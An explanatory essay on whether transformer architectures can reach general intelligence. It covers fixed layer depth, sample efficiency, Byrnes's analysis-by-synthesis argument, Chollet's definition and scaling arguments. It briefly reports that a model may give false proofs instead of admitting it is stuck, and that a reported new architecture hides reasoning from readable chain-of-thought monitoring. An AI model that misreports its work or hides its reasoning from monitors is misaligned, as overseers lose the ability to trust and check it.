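# Can transformers reach general intelligence? Sample efficiency, fixed depth and behaviour outside the training distribution

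## How a transformer computes, and what counts as general intelligence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of text fragments (tokens) through a fixed stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes it as the critical component of essentially all large language models in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about whether transformers can achieve that breadth.

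In his 2020 essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steven Byrnes gave three reasons for doubt, with what he described as very low confidence. Transformers may need too much data to form new concepts. Their fixed number of layers may limit how long they can deliberate. And they may only imitate the kind of information processing that intelligence needs, and so should fail in unfamiliar situations. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agrees. On the barrier view, the transformer's design is itself an obstacle to general intelligence. On the sufficiency view, transformers trained and used broadly as they are now can reach it. On the addition view, a transformer can be a main part of a generally intelligent system but needs something more, such as recurrence, memory or lasting updates to its weights. Much of the dispute depends on what a transformer does step by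 step and on what people mean by general intelligence.

### One token through GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, the model Byrnes had in mind, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 175 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training), 96 layers, and a window of 2,048 tokens.

When the network processes the prompt "The capital of France is", it uses an embedding table to turn the last token, "is", into a vector of 12,288 numbers. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. It does the same for the other tokens at the same time.

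The vector then enters layer 1, where attention moves information between positions. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. If "is" sits at position $i$, the layer compares its query with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and uses the result to mix the values:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad y_i = W^{(O)} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

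Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W^{(O)}$ is a learned matrix that brings the mixture back to full width. Softmax converts the scores $s_{i,j}$ into positive weights $\alpha_{i,j}$ that sum to one. If the query at "is" matches the key at "France" well, the value from "France" dominates the mixture. Each GPT-3 layer runs 96 of these comparisons (heads) in parallel, each with its own matrices. A mask blocks every position after $i$, so no position receives information from later in the text. GPT-3 differs slightly from the textbook design because its layers alternate between attention over the whole window and attention over a local band.

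The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each position separately. It expands the vector to four times its width, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. Both parts of the layer add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. The output of layer 96 is therefore the original embedding plus 192 updates, two from each layer.

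An output matrix turns that final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "Paris" gets most of the probability. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Its serial depth, meaning the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, depends on the number of layers and not on the question. In a 96-layer model, every token goes through 96 layers, whether the prompt is a nursery rhyme or a hard sum. A longer prompt adds work that runs in parallel, but no extra layers.

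### What can pass between positions

Each layer works on the outputs of the layer below it, so attention carries information forward in the text and up through the layers. If layer 60 at "France" computes something useful, layers 61 and above at "is" can use it, but layer 5 at "is" can't. This is true even when the model generates text one token at a time, where all 96 layers at the earlier position finish before layer 1 at the new position begins.

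Later layers can pass information back to earlier layers only through the token the model writes. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, whereas the vector that produced it has thousands of components. While the model reads a prompt, it lacks even this route, because the user has already fixed the tokens.

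The restriction can cause wrong answers. Some questions take two steps, and the model needs the answer to the first to look up the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on failures in which the model resolved the first step too late for its remaining layers to complete the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.

Designers accept this limitation because it makes training fast. During training the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If there were a path from deep layers to shallow ones at the next position, the hardware would have to process the positions in turn. Fan and colleagues (2020) added such a path in the Feedback Transformer, described in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, and training slowed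 for this reason. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, approximate the path with two parallel training passes. On a model with 1.6 billion parameters, the gain was equivalent to training on about 1.38 times as much text. The missing path therefore looks like a moderate handicap for ordinary text prediction at that scale. Whether it matters more for long chains of reasoning is a separate question.

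The key-value cache saves computation but does not remove the restriction. Because of the mask, later tokens cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so software stores and reuses them instead of recomputing the whole text for each new token. For GPT-3, the cache holds 96 layers × 2 × 12,288 numbers, or about 2.4 million, per token. Each layer can still access only the keys and values at its own depth, so the cache adds no new routes for information, and it does not change the weights.

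### Training, prompting and written reasoning

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The network predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts all the weights to make the correct token more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way. Fine-tuning then continues to adjust the weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to Brown and colleagues.

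Developers now usually add reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model generates whole answers, human raters or an automatic checker score them, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to judge the answers, but nobody has to supply the correct text. After this training, the developer normally freezes the weights.

In-context learning happens with the weights frozen. The user puts worked examples in the prompt (GPT-3's window typically held between 10 and 100), followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern. Only the activations change, which are the temporary values the network computes for that input. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from training, and much of the later debate is about this question.

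A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then rereads before it answers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since revised) describes prompting for it with examples that include the reasoning steps or with the words "Let's think step by step". Each token in the chain requires another forward pass. A thousand tokens could in principle give GPT-3 a serial chain of about 96,000 layers, provided that the tokens record whatever the lower layers need next. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers are provably more powerful with a chain of thought than without one.

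### Pass, model and system

People use "transformer" for three different objects, and an argument about one of them often does not carry over to the others.

| Object | Serial steps available | What can persist |
|---|---|---|
| A single forward pass | Fixed by the number of layers | One output token, plus cached keys and values |
| A model that generates and rereads text | Grows with the amount of text it writes | The text and the cache, up to the length of the window |
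| A system with tools, stored notes or weight updates | No fixed limit from the layer count | Files, notes or changed weights |

Byrnes wrote that if a transformer's layers simulate roughly the first 100 milliseconds of a brain's search for an explanation, "that's all you can ever get". This follows for a single pass. But a model that writes out its working gets many passes, and whether they can extend the search depends on whether text can carry unfinished reasoning well enough from one pass to the next.

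His point about concepts, on the other hand, is about weights. He had little doubt that GPT-style models could quickly change their *activations* in response to a thought-provoking text, but he was sceptical that one good explanation in the training data would change their *weights* enough for them to use a new concept properly. A system that stores the explanation and retrieves it later doesn't quite fit either case, and its successes are weak evidence of what a forward pass can do.

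### Rival meanings of general intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how much each task differs from what the system has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. For Chollet, skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like with enough data or built-in knowledge.

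Chollet also separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the procedure that builds and trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the frozen network is the skill program. GPT-3 with its weights frozen would then be a skill program rather than an intelligent system. In-context learning complicates this distinction, because a frozen network can learn a task from ten examples in its prompt, though what it learns lasts only for the length of that prompt.

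Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether a concept this broad can be reduced to it.

The main alternative definitions judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it acquired those abilities. One kind requires human-level performance across a wide range of tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes two versions of this. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades depth of performance separately from breadth, while a psychometric proposal by 33 authors requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. Economic definitions instead require a system to be able to do most economically valuable work, so the relevant evidence is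 about replacing labour.

The same system can count as generally intelligent under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The systems qualified only under a performance-based definition. They did not qualify under the psychometric and skill-acquisition approaches, and there was not enough evidence on labour to judge them under the economic one. One author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have changed since, so the individual results deserve less weight than the fact that they differ.

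The choice of definition matters most for sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level. A machine might do any office job as well as a good employee, but only after training on a thousand human lifetimes of text for each profession. By Chollet's definition, it would fall short of human-level intelligence however well it worked, because experience is part of the measure. Treating pretraining as a stand-in for evolution would not change this, since Chollet discounts prior knowledge as well as practice. The same machine would meet the performance and economic definitions, under which needing so much data only makes it more expensive to train.

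A machine that needs a lot of data to learn could still fall short of those other definitions, though less directly. Many jobs require people to learn an unfamiliar procedure from one demonstration, and a machine that cannot do this will fail at them. But that is an empirical claim about the jobs and the machine, and it has to be tested. The claim that transformers cannot be generally intelligent because they learn inefficiently is true by definition only under a definition like Chollet's.

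### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the strongest closed systems are transformers of the kind described above. OpenAI published GPT-3's layer count in 2020, but in 2023 it withheld GPT-4's architecture, size and training method, citing competition and safety. ZDNET's *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure* reported that GPT-4's technical paper had two sentences on how the program was built. They described a "Transformer-style" model pretrained to predict the next token and then tuned with human feedback.

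Disclosure has not recovered since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, and Stanford (2025) reported an average of 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic model information, a category that includes size and architecture. That edition assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so it does not cover the systems of 2026. For newer models, Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent. Outsiders have to guess even the number of layers, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts at "probably around 100" for frontier models.

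The most important case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim that OpenAI built Astra with a new architecture to a report in *The Information*. The reported technique is "recurrent depth", which Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) describes as moving some of the reasoning out of readable text and into internal activations. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, called on OpenAI to publish more about the design. OpenAI's chief scientist responded to the concern about monitoring by saying that the company is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. As of December 2026, public knowledge of Astra's architecture still appears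 to come from press reports.

If those reports are right, Astra's results are evidence of what a transformer with added recurrence can do, not of what a plain one could have done. If the reports are wrong, the results may support the sufficiency view. Other developers may have made unreported changes, though some describe theirs. Xiong and colleagues note, for example, that Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for each token. A closed model's failures are also hard to interpret, because they may come from its training data or the software around it rather than its architecture. Clearer evidence comes from proofs, from models with published designs, and from small transformers that researchers train themselves, although the small ones differ greatly from the systems people are arguing about.

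## The case that the architecture is a barrier

The three weaknesses that Byrnes saw in transformers follow from a theory of how people think. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* he describes a kind of computation that he believes the brain performs, suggests that general intelligence needs it, and then considers how well a transformer could copy it. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Any given architecture can run some algorithms only at an exorbitant cost.
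2. People perceive, understand and plan by searching through a large stock of generative models, which they combine until they find a combination that fits.
3. General intelligence plausibly requires this kind of search.
4. A transformer learns to approximate the search, at roughly one step per layer, instead of performing it directly.
5. The approximation has a different inductive bias, meaning a different built-in preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. It therefore takes more data to learn, and it holds only within the range of the training data.

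Byrnes concludes that even a very large transformer might be unable to do some things that a general intelligence must do.

### What an architecture can run cheaply

Byrnes uses Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, to illustrate how inefficient it can be to run the wrong algorithm. The program examines a move, the possible replies and the answers to those, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. DeepMind's engineers wrote this procedure by hand. A recurrent network could in principle learn it from data, because such networks can compute anything a computer can, but Byrnes thought it would run absurdly slowly. The chip would run matrix multiplications in parallel, the matrix multiplications would emulate a serial computer, and the serial computer would emulate tree search, which itself runs best in parallel. He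 guessed that this would be about a million times less efficient than the engineers' version, but he had not measured it and said that his confidence in this part was low.

Byrnes first made the claim about deep neural networks in general. Gwern, a writer on AI scaling, objected in the comments that TreeQN, a neural network that builds and evaluates its own search tree, already existed and didn't seem to run a million times slower. Gwern also pointed out that AlphaZero's network plays very strongly with the search switched off, and bet that a larger network could match the full system with ten to a thousand times more computation. In response, Byrnes narrowed the claim to say that any specific framework, such as GPT-like transformers, will have some algorithms it cannot run efficiently.

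That is hard to deny, but it doesn't prove much, because brains have the same problem. Another commenter noted that people are terrible at multiplying matrices in their heads and still count as generally intelligent. Byrnes replied that people have no low-level access to their own neurons, and that GPT-3 would likewise do badly if a user asked it to simulate one of its own attention layers. That is a fair answer about matrices, but running some algorithms badly would keep transformers from general intelligence only if general intelligence requires one of those algorithms.

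Byrnes also didn't think that more computation would automatically solve the problem. Rich Sutton observed in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Byrnes agreed, but he pointed out that this doesn't mean every general method will succeed with enough computation. A plain fully connected network is a general method, but he thought no amount of computation would make it do what a transformer does.

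### Analysis by synthesis

Byrnes's candidate for the essential algorithm is analysis by synthesis, or explaining an observation by searching for the causes that would have produced it. In this sense, a generative model is a model of how causes produce observations. The "G" in GPT stands for "generative" too, but there it means only that the network can produce text.

His simplest example is the recognition of handwritten digits. An ordinary classifier learns to go directly from the pixels to a label. The system that Byrnes describes has ten generative models, each a neural network that has learned how images of one digit vary. When it receives a new image $x$, it checks how well each model can account for the image and picks the best explanation:

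$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; p(x \mid k)\, p(k)$$

Here $p(x \mid k)$ is the probability of the image if the digit is $k$, and $p(k)$ is how common that digit is. A badly written 7 might confuse an ordinary classifier, but the "7" model can account for it with a slanted stroke and a short bar, while the "1" model has no good way to produce the bar. Byrnes found it suggestive that this system made mistakes similar to people's and resisted adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.

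Ten digits can each have their own model, but the world contains far too many possible things for that. Byrnes proposes that the brain combines models instead. A person who has never seen a purple jar can imagine one, because the models for "purple" and "jar" make compatible predictions. They can't imagine "stationary dancing", because its two parts contradict each other. If someone mentions a "banana blanket", a listener tries a few combinations and probably settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas. Byrnes thinks planning works similarly. To fit a book into a nearly full bag, a person searches for a way to turn the book and move the other contents so that the book ends up inside.

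Because the space of combinations is so large, a longer search can give a better answer, as when someone spots a camouflaged animal after staring at a picture for a minute. One model can also activate another and then, depending on the result, a third, which lets the brain work as a slow serial computer for deliberate thought.

Byrnes puts the most weight on people's ability to learn a concept from very little data. His example is a reader new to "quantum capacitance", a term from physics. After a couple of descriptions and some thought, the reader has a usable mental model, perhaps without having seen a worked example. Byrnes gives three reasons why this is possible. The reader builds the concept from pieces they already have, using the textbook's analogies to choose the pieces. The concept also has to agree with everything else the reader believes about physics, which rules out most alternatives.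 Finally, the reader can test many candidate models against the same few known cases. Byrnes is comparing learners who already have many models, so he doesn't count the years of study that came first.

His account leaves a large engineering problem open. He acknowledged in the comments that it isn't obvious how to join typical neural generative models in this way, and that a working system would also need an efficient way to search the combinations. The neuroscience papers he relied on were partly incompatible with each other. The digit recogniser therefore illustrates the idea but is weak evidence that it scales.

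### From imitation to three deficiencies

Byrnes suggested that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search. In a procedure known as message passing, the connected parts of a probabilistic model repeatedly send each other updates until they settle on a consistent explanation. Byrnes guessed that one transformer layer could approximate one round of these updates. Attention could connect the relevant parts, and residual connections would let each layer make a small adjustment. He had not worked this out in detail, but he liked the hypothesis because he already believed that GPT-3 had human-like concepts and could combine them.

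Byrnes attributed the trouble to the difference between performing an algorithm and imitating it. A system built for this kind of search will carry it out on any input. A transformer will imitate the search on inputs that resemble its training data, and it could equally well have learned many unrelated computations. He derived three deficiencies from this.

| Deficiency | What Byrnes claimed | Assumptions it relies on |
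|---|---|---|
| Poor sample efficiency | Training a transformer takes dramatically more data than training a system built around generative models, which makes it difficult or impossible for the transformer to learn or create concepts that people are not already using | Generative models are easier to learn, and the transformer's inductive bias fits the world less well (premises 2 and 5) |
| A ceiling on deliberation | The finite number of layers limits the quality of the search and the time the model can spend on it | Each layer performs about one step, and the model cannot continue the search in a later pass (premise 4) |
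| Breakdown in unfamiliar cases | The imitation fails in some edge cases and produces strange behaviour outside the training distribution | Training produces an approximation instead of the algorithm itself (premises 4 and 5) |

Byrnes thought the model's inability to form new concepts and add them permanently to its knowledge was an especially serious obstacle. He was "not too sure" about the breakdown in unfamiliar cases. He set aside GPT-3's lack of a body, vision and a reward signal because he thought OpenAI hadn't got round to adding them.

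Of the three claimed deficiencies, poor sample efficiency depends most on Byrnes's theory of the brain, which is his reason for thinking that transformers are inherently inefficient and that better training won't fix the problem. Even if the theory is wrong, a fixed number of layers still limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass, and a model trained on a narrow range of cases may still fail outside it. Researchers can test both of these points directly.

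### Can written text get past the ceiling?

A commenter objected to the ceiling on deliberation, pointing out that GPT-3 answered some questions correctly only when the prompt made it talk through the problem first. Byrnes agreed that this helped "to some extent", but doubted that it would let a model develop an idea, compress it into a single unit and then build on it. If a 96-layer model needed 30 layers (a number he made up for illustration) to recover the idea from its own notes, only 66 would be left to do anything new with it. The key-value cache does not make the recovered idea available to the earlier layers.

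Another commenter asked whether 66 layers might be enough, or a deeper model more than enough. Byrnes agreed that more layers would allow more steps, but he still expected a limit. He gave the example of inventing a gadget that takes 500 insights, many of which make sense only to someone who already understands the earlier ones. He argued that people manage this by absorbing each insight into long-term memory, so a transformer would have to move its insights from its activations into its weights. He speculated that a person could help by spotting a promising idea in the model's output, writing twenty paragraphs that use it and fine-tuning the model on them. He also acknowledged that adding recurrence might change the answer completely.

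This reply turns the claim about limited layers into a claim about memory, that notes are a poor substitute for learning because a reader must understand them again each time. The argument that deliberation has a limit then becomes partly a version of the claim about concepts, and it matters how much a model can recover from its notes and how quickly.

### The Bayesian version

One commenter thought Byrnes had undersold the argument about sample efficiency and offered a stronger version. On this account, a learner is sample-efficient to the extent that it approximates Bayesian reasoning. For problems of this kind, Bayesian reasoning uses generative models, so an efficient learner needs generative models "or a good approximation thereof". But GPT-style training never teaches the network what generative models are in general, which would let it make new ones easily, so it has to learn each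 one laboriously.

The Bayesian ideal is easy to write down. If $D$ is the data so far and $\theta$ ranges over possible models of the world, the prediction for a new case is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The learner weights each model by its prior plausibility and how well it explains the data, then averages the models' predictions. With a sensible prior, a few observations can rule out most of the models, which is roughly what happens to the reader of the physics textbook.

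The equation also shows a gap in the argument. A learner needs only the prediction on the left, and doesn't have to store or search the models on the right if it can get the same prediction another way. A network trained on many different tasks might learn to go straight from the data to a good prediction. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the network does most of the computation once, during training. Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis*, argues that networks trained across many tasks do learn this, acquire useful priors and become far more sample-efficient. If so, the commenter's last step is wrong, because the network has learned something general about how to learn. The commenter was least certain of that step, and thought mathematical analysis or a simulation could check it.

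But Gwern's reply does not fully answer Byrnes. Amortised inference happens in the activations while the network processes its input, but Byrnes's doubt was about lasting changes to the weights. He thought learning in the activations could take a model only "a couple steps" beyond the concepts people already use often. A defender of transformers therefore has to show either that training can make lasting use of a single explanation, or that in-context learning can go much further than Byrnes expected.

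### Are generative models really simpler?

Much of the argument depends on the claim that a generative model is simpler than a discriminative one, which goes directly from an observation to an answer. A commenter questioned this, pointing out that it is easier to tell cats from dogs than to draw them, and that most children can recognise objects long before they can draw them.

Byrnes replied that drawing is a poor test, since the hard part may be getting an imagined cat onto paper. He also thought that people recognise cats by using generative models, though this assumes the disputed theory of the brain. He was more confident about mathematics and engineering, where working out what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation is much easier than looking at a theorem and immediately knowing the first step of its proof. He conceded that the case was "less obvious" for images, but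 still found it plausible that a program able to draw any possible eye would be simpler than an equally good eye detector, because existing detectors mistake some patterns of random noise for eyes.

Neither direction is simpler in general. A program can separate daytime photographs from night-time ones fairly well just by measuring average brightness, whereas a model that could produce all those photographs would have to represent streets, faces and weather. By contrast, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. Byrnes's claim looks strongest where a few simple rules generate a huge variety of outcomes and the learner has to answer many different questions about them. These conditions fit science and engineering better than ordinary recognition.

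Even in those favourable cases, a transformer might acquire much of the skill without having the brain's kind of search built in. Byrnes noted that a system can learn the hard direction by running a generative model many times and training on the results, which he compared to AlphaZero learning from games against itself. A transformer could presumably do the same if something else, such as a proof checker or a simulator, supplied the forward model. In a separate discussion, Byrnes accepted that finding the right generative model is a harder search problem, both in learning and in use. He thought that doing so led to better generalisation, and that a person can even learn something by staring into space and running experiments in their head. But he added that it wasn't obvious how much sample efficiency matters when so much data is available for predictive learning.

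### Does general intelligence need the brain's method?

Byrnes argues that analysis by synthesis is essential mostly by pointing to things people can do with it, which shows at best that the method is sufficient. When he asked himself whether it was necessary, he answered that it felt that way to him, "but maybe I'm anthropomorphizing".

One commenter doubted that people use the efficient method when they think hard. People seem to do arithmetic and formal logic clumsily, by adapting abilities that evolved for something else, and they might plan in a similar way. In that case, a transformer's clumsy imitation wouldn't be so different from what brains do. Byrnes disagreed. He thought the search over combinable models is built in, but warned that he was less confident than he sounded.

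Neither a performance-based definition of general intelligence nor Chollet's requires the brain's algorithm, since another method might perform as well or learn as efficiently. The premise that general intelligence needs this kind of search is an empirical conjecture and probably the weakest part of the argument.

Byrnes was openly uncertain and nearly deleted the essay instead of posting it. When a reader took his conclusion as an emphatic "no", he said he didn't feel emphatic. He doubted both his picture of intelligence and where he had placed transformers within it, and he thought added memory, tree search or recurrence might fill the gaps. He considered it very unlikely that general intelligence would look nothing like a deep neural network. He divided his belief among four possibilities, ranging from modest efficiency improvements that aren't strictly necessary to essential new steps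 outside the usual operations of deep learning. His 2020 position therefore spans the barrier and addition views and leaves some room for the sufficiency view.

In his 2023 note, he warned that his views may have changed but did not say which parts of the essay he no longer accepts. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, also from 2023, he argued that even people who expect large language models to stall shouldn't feel very sure that transformative AI is more than 10 or 20 years away, because researchers could invent and scale up other techniques in that time. His 2026 argument instead concerns whether a model that learns by imitation can acquire the ability to keep learning.

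A limit on transformers also need not limit systems that contain them. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, which mainly gives reasons for scepticism about scaling, takes seriously a suggestion by the AI researcher Connor Leahy that a large transformer could serve as the world model for an otherwise simple reinforcement-learning agent. One of Byrnes's commenters bet that the first general intelligence would have a crucial GPT-like part alongside other components. Byrnes thought this possible, but noted that new algorithms sometimes replace old ones entirely, as in GPT-3, which has none of the recurrent modules that earlier language models used.

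### Benson-Tilsen on creating concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion without Byrnes's theory of the brain. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, who expected AGI much sooner, he argues that a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them, he argues, through an enormous search that tested each design by the mind it produced over a lifetime. He thinks human researchers have found few of these ideas, and that the success of current systems is not strong evidence that researchers have found the rest.

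He thinks language models lack the ability to gain ideas "originarily", which means working them out for oneself instead of copying them. The ideas don't have to be new to the world. A child, he says, forms the concept of a chair mostly independently and then learns to attach the word "chair" to it. In the discussion after the debate, he said that further training gives language models more partial concepts, but inefficiently, and that they mostly get only what is already in the data. People, by contrast, quickly pick up new analogies, create concepts and rework the ones they have.

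Benson-Tilsen therefore disagrees with several participants who thought that language models mainly lack long-term memory and the ability to keep updating their weights. He replied that continued training of the present kind would only produce more partial concepts. He suspects that people who expect more are imagining what they themselves would gain from memory or feedback. People can make good use of new feedback because they already have the machinery for it, and he sees no reason to assume that a language model does too. Byrnes's essay treats the path from activations to weights as a central problem, so a good way of updating the weights would answer much of its argument. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would not be enough unless the learning process itself were also different.

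In support, he observes that models do poorly on truly novel tasks, that they need a great deal of data, and that a person with the same knowledge could achieve far more. Demski agreed with all three points. He described long conversations about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, in which a model explained textbook material without any error he could find, then made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the material in a slightly new way.

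But Demski did not think that these failures had to be fundamental. A model may produce a false proof, for instance, because its training rewards it for giving users what they ask for and not for reporting that it is stuck. Such a model might still be able to recognise a valid step. He had not tried his category theory questions on the reasoning models of the time, and the examples are even weaker evidence about the systems of 2026. A list of failures is not enough to support Benson-Tilsen's inference, because poor training and a missing algorithm can produce the same mistakes. The debate's opening statements also give no evidence for his claim about how children learn.

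One strength of his view is that he has said what would count against it. If a model reached GPT-4's level after training on only about ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years, he would find it very strange and would probably shorten his timelines somewhat. He would change his mind much more if a model created interesting new concepts, or rediscovered an important old one, such as Cantor's diagonal argument (a proof that some infinities are larger than others), without having learned it from people.

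### LeCun and Chollet

Yann LeCun and François Chollet are two of the best-known critics of the idea that large language models will become generally intelligent. Neither bases his argument on the number of layers in a transformer.

LeCun still holds that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and use that knowledge to plan. Like Byrnes, he thinks prediction is central to how the brain learns. But he wants a machine to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, and he thinks generating every detail of the observation is wasteful. He objects more to the data language models learn from and what they are trained to predict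 than to the transformer itself, and I-JEPA, an early image model based on his proposal, uses transformers.

Chollet's objection comes from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He has argued that language models mainly store and reapply patterns from their training data, and that a new task requires a system to assemble a new program on the spot. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples. Like Byrnes's proposal, this involves a search over reusable parts when a new problem arrives, but Chollet's parts are pieces of code, and his argument does not require the brain to work this way. He also expects neural networks to guide the search, which puts him closer to the addition view than to the claim that transformers are a dead end.

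## The case that transformers will suffice, alone or with additions

People who expect transformers to reach general intelligence can accept much of Byrnes's description and argue that the deficiencies won't matter in practice. They don't have to show that transformers think as brains do, or even learn efficiently. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the dispute as a conversation between an invented Believer and Skeptic, and contains many of the arguments people still use. These arguments make different assumptions, so if one is wrong, the others may still be right.

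### Scale and reinforcement learning

When developers train larger transformers on more text, the error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 fitted a curve of this form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from experiments. $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Patel's Believer points out that performance had improved consistently as compute grew about a hundred-million-fold, and that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

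Better prediction of text might bring intelligence because text describes the world. Understanding evolution, for example, helps a model predict the next paragraph of a book on evolution. Patel thought that a model whose error fell to $E$ could automate most cognitive work. His Skeptic replies that models already beat people at predicting the next token without being more intelligent than people, so this error may be a poor measure of the abilities that matter. The argument from prediction would fail if larger models kept getting better at prediction while their results on varied, unfamiliar work levelled off.

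Reinforcement learning is a second source of improvement. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts. Reinforcing those successes can raise the rate to 10 and then 90 in 100, and the developer then moves on to harder problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 100 attempts, that is about 63% if $p$ is 1 in 100, but only 0.01% if $p$ is 1 in a million, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. Pretraining therefore has to get the model to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve the skill.

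In 2023 the Skeptic could claim that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning improves a model's underlying abilities. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in mathematics and coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Software can check answers in those fields, but nobody has an equally good way to check the choice of a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take years to appear.

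Long tasks also take a lot of computation to learn from. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained why in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a single grade for all of them. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, which would let the model learn from a dead end sooner. Sutskever expected this to save computation, but he thought the slower method could eventually do the same things.

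### Paying for the data once

Even if a transformer needs thousands of times more data than a person, its developer can train it once and copy the result, whereas each new doctor has to go through medical school. If training costs $C$ and running one copy costs $c$, then each of $n$ copies costs $C/n + c$. A training run costing 10 billion dollars would add only 1,000 dollars per copy if ten million copies did useful work.

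Self-driving cars already work this way. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares the 50 hours of supervised driving its writer needed for a Florida licence with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's system has driven, plus billions more in simulation. The system learns extremely inefficiently, but every car in the fleet benefits from what it learns.

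The argument assumes that all the copies need roughly the same knowledge. Much of what an employee learns is local, such as how one company's software tends to break or what a particular client dislikes. If each copy has to learn such things separately and needs more examples than the job provides, sample inefficiency is again a problem at every workplace, unless the model can learn them from text in its context window instead of through changes to its weights. More money wouldn't solve this, because the examples don't exist. The argument is therefore stronger for translation, where the same skill serves almost everyone, than for managing a particular team.

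### Making more data

A developer can make up for inefficient training by spending more only if there is enough data to train on. In the formula above, more weights reduce the second term but leave $B/D^{\beta}$ unchanged, so a fixed stock of text limits how far the error can fall. Patel's Skeptic estimated that training a model to write a scientific paper reliably would take about $10^{35}$ arithmetic operations and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to be available.

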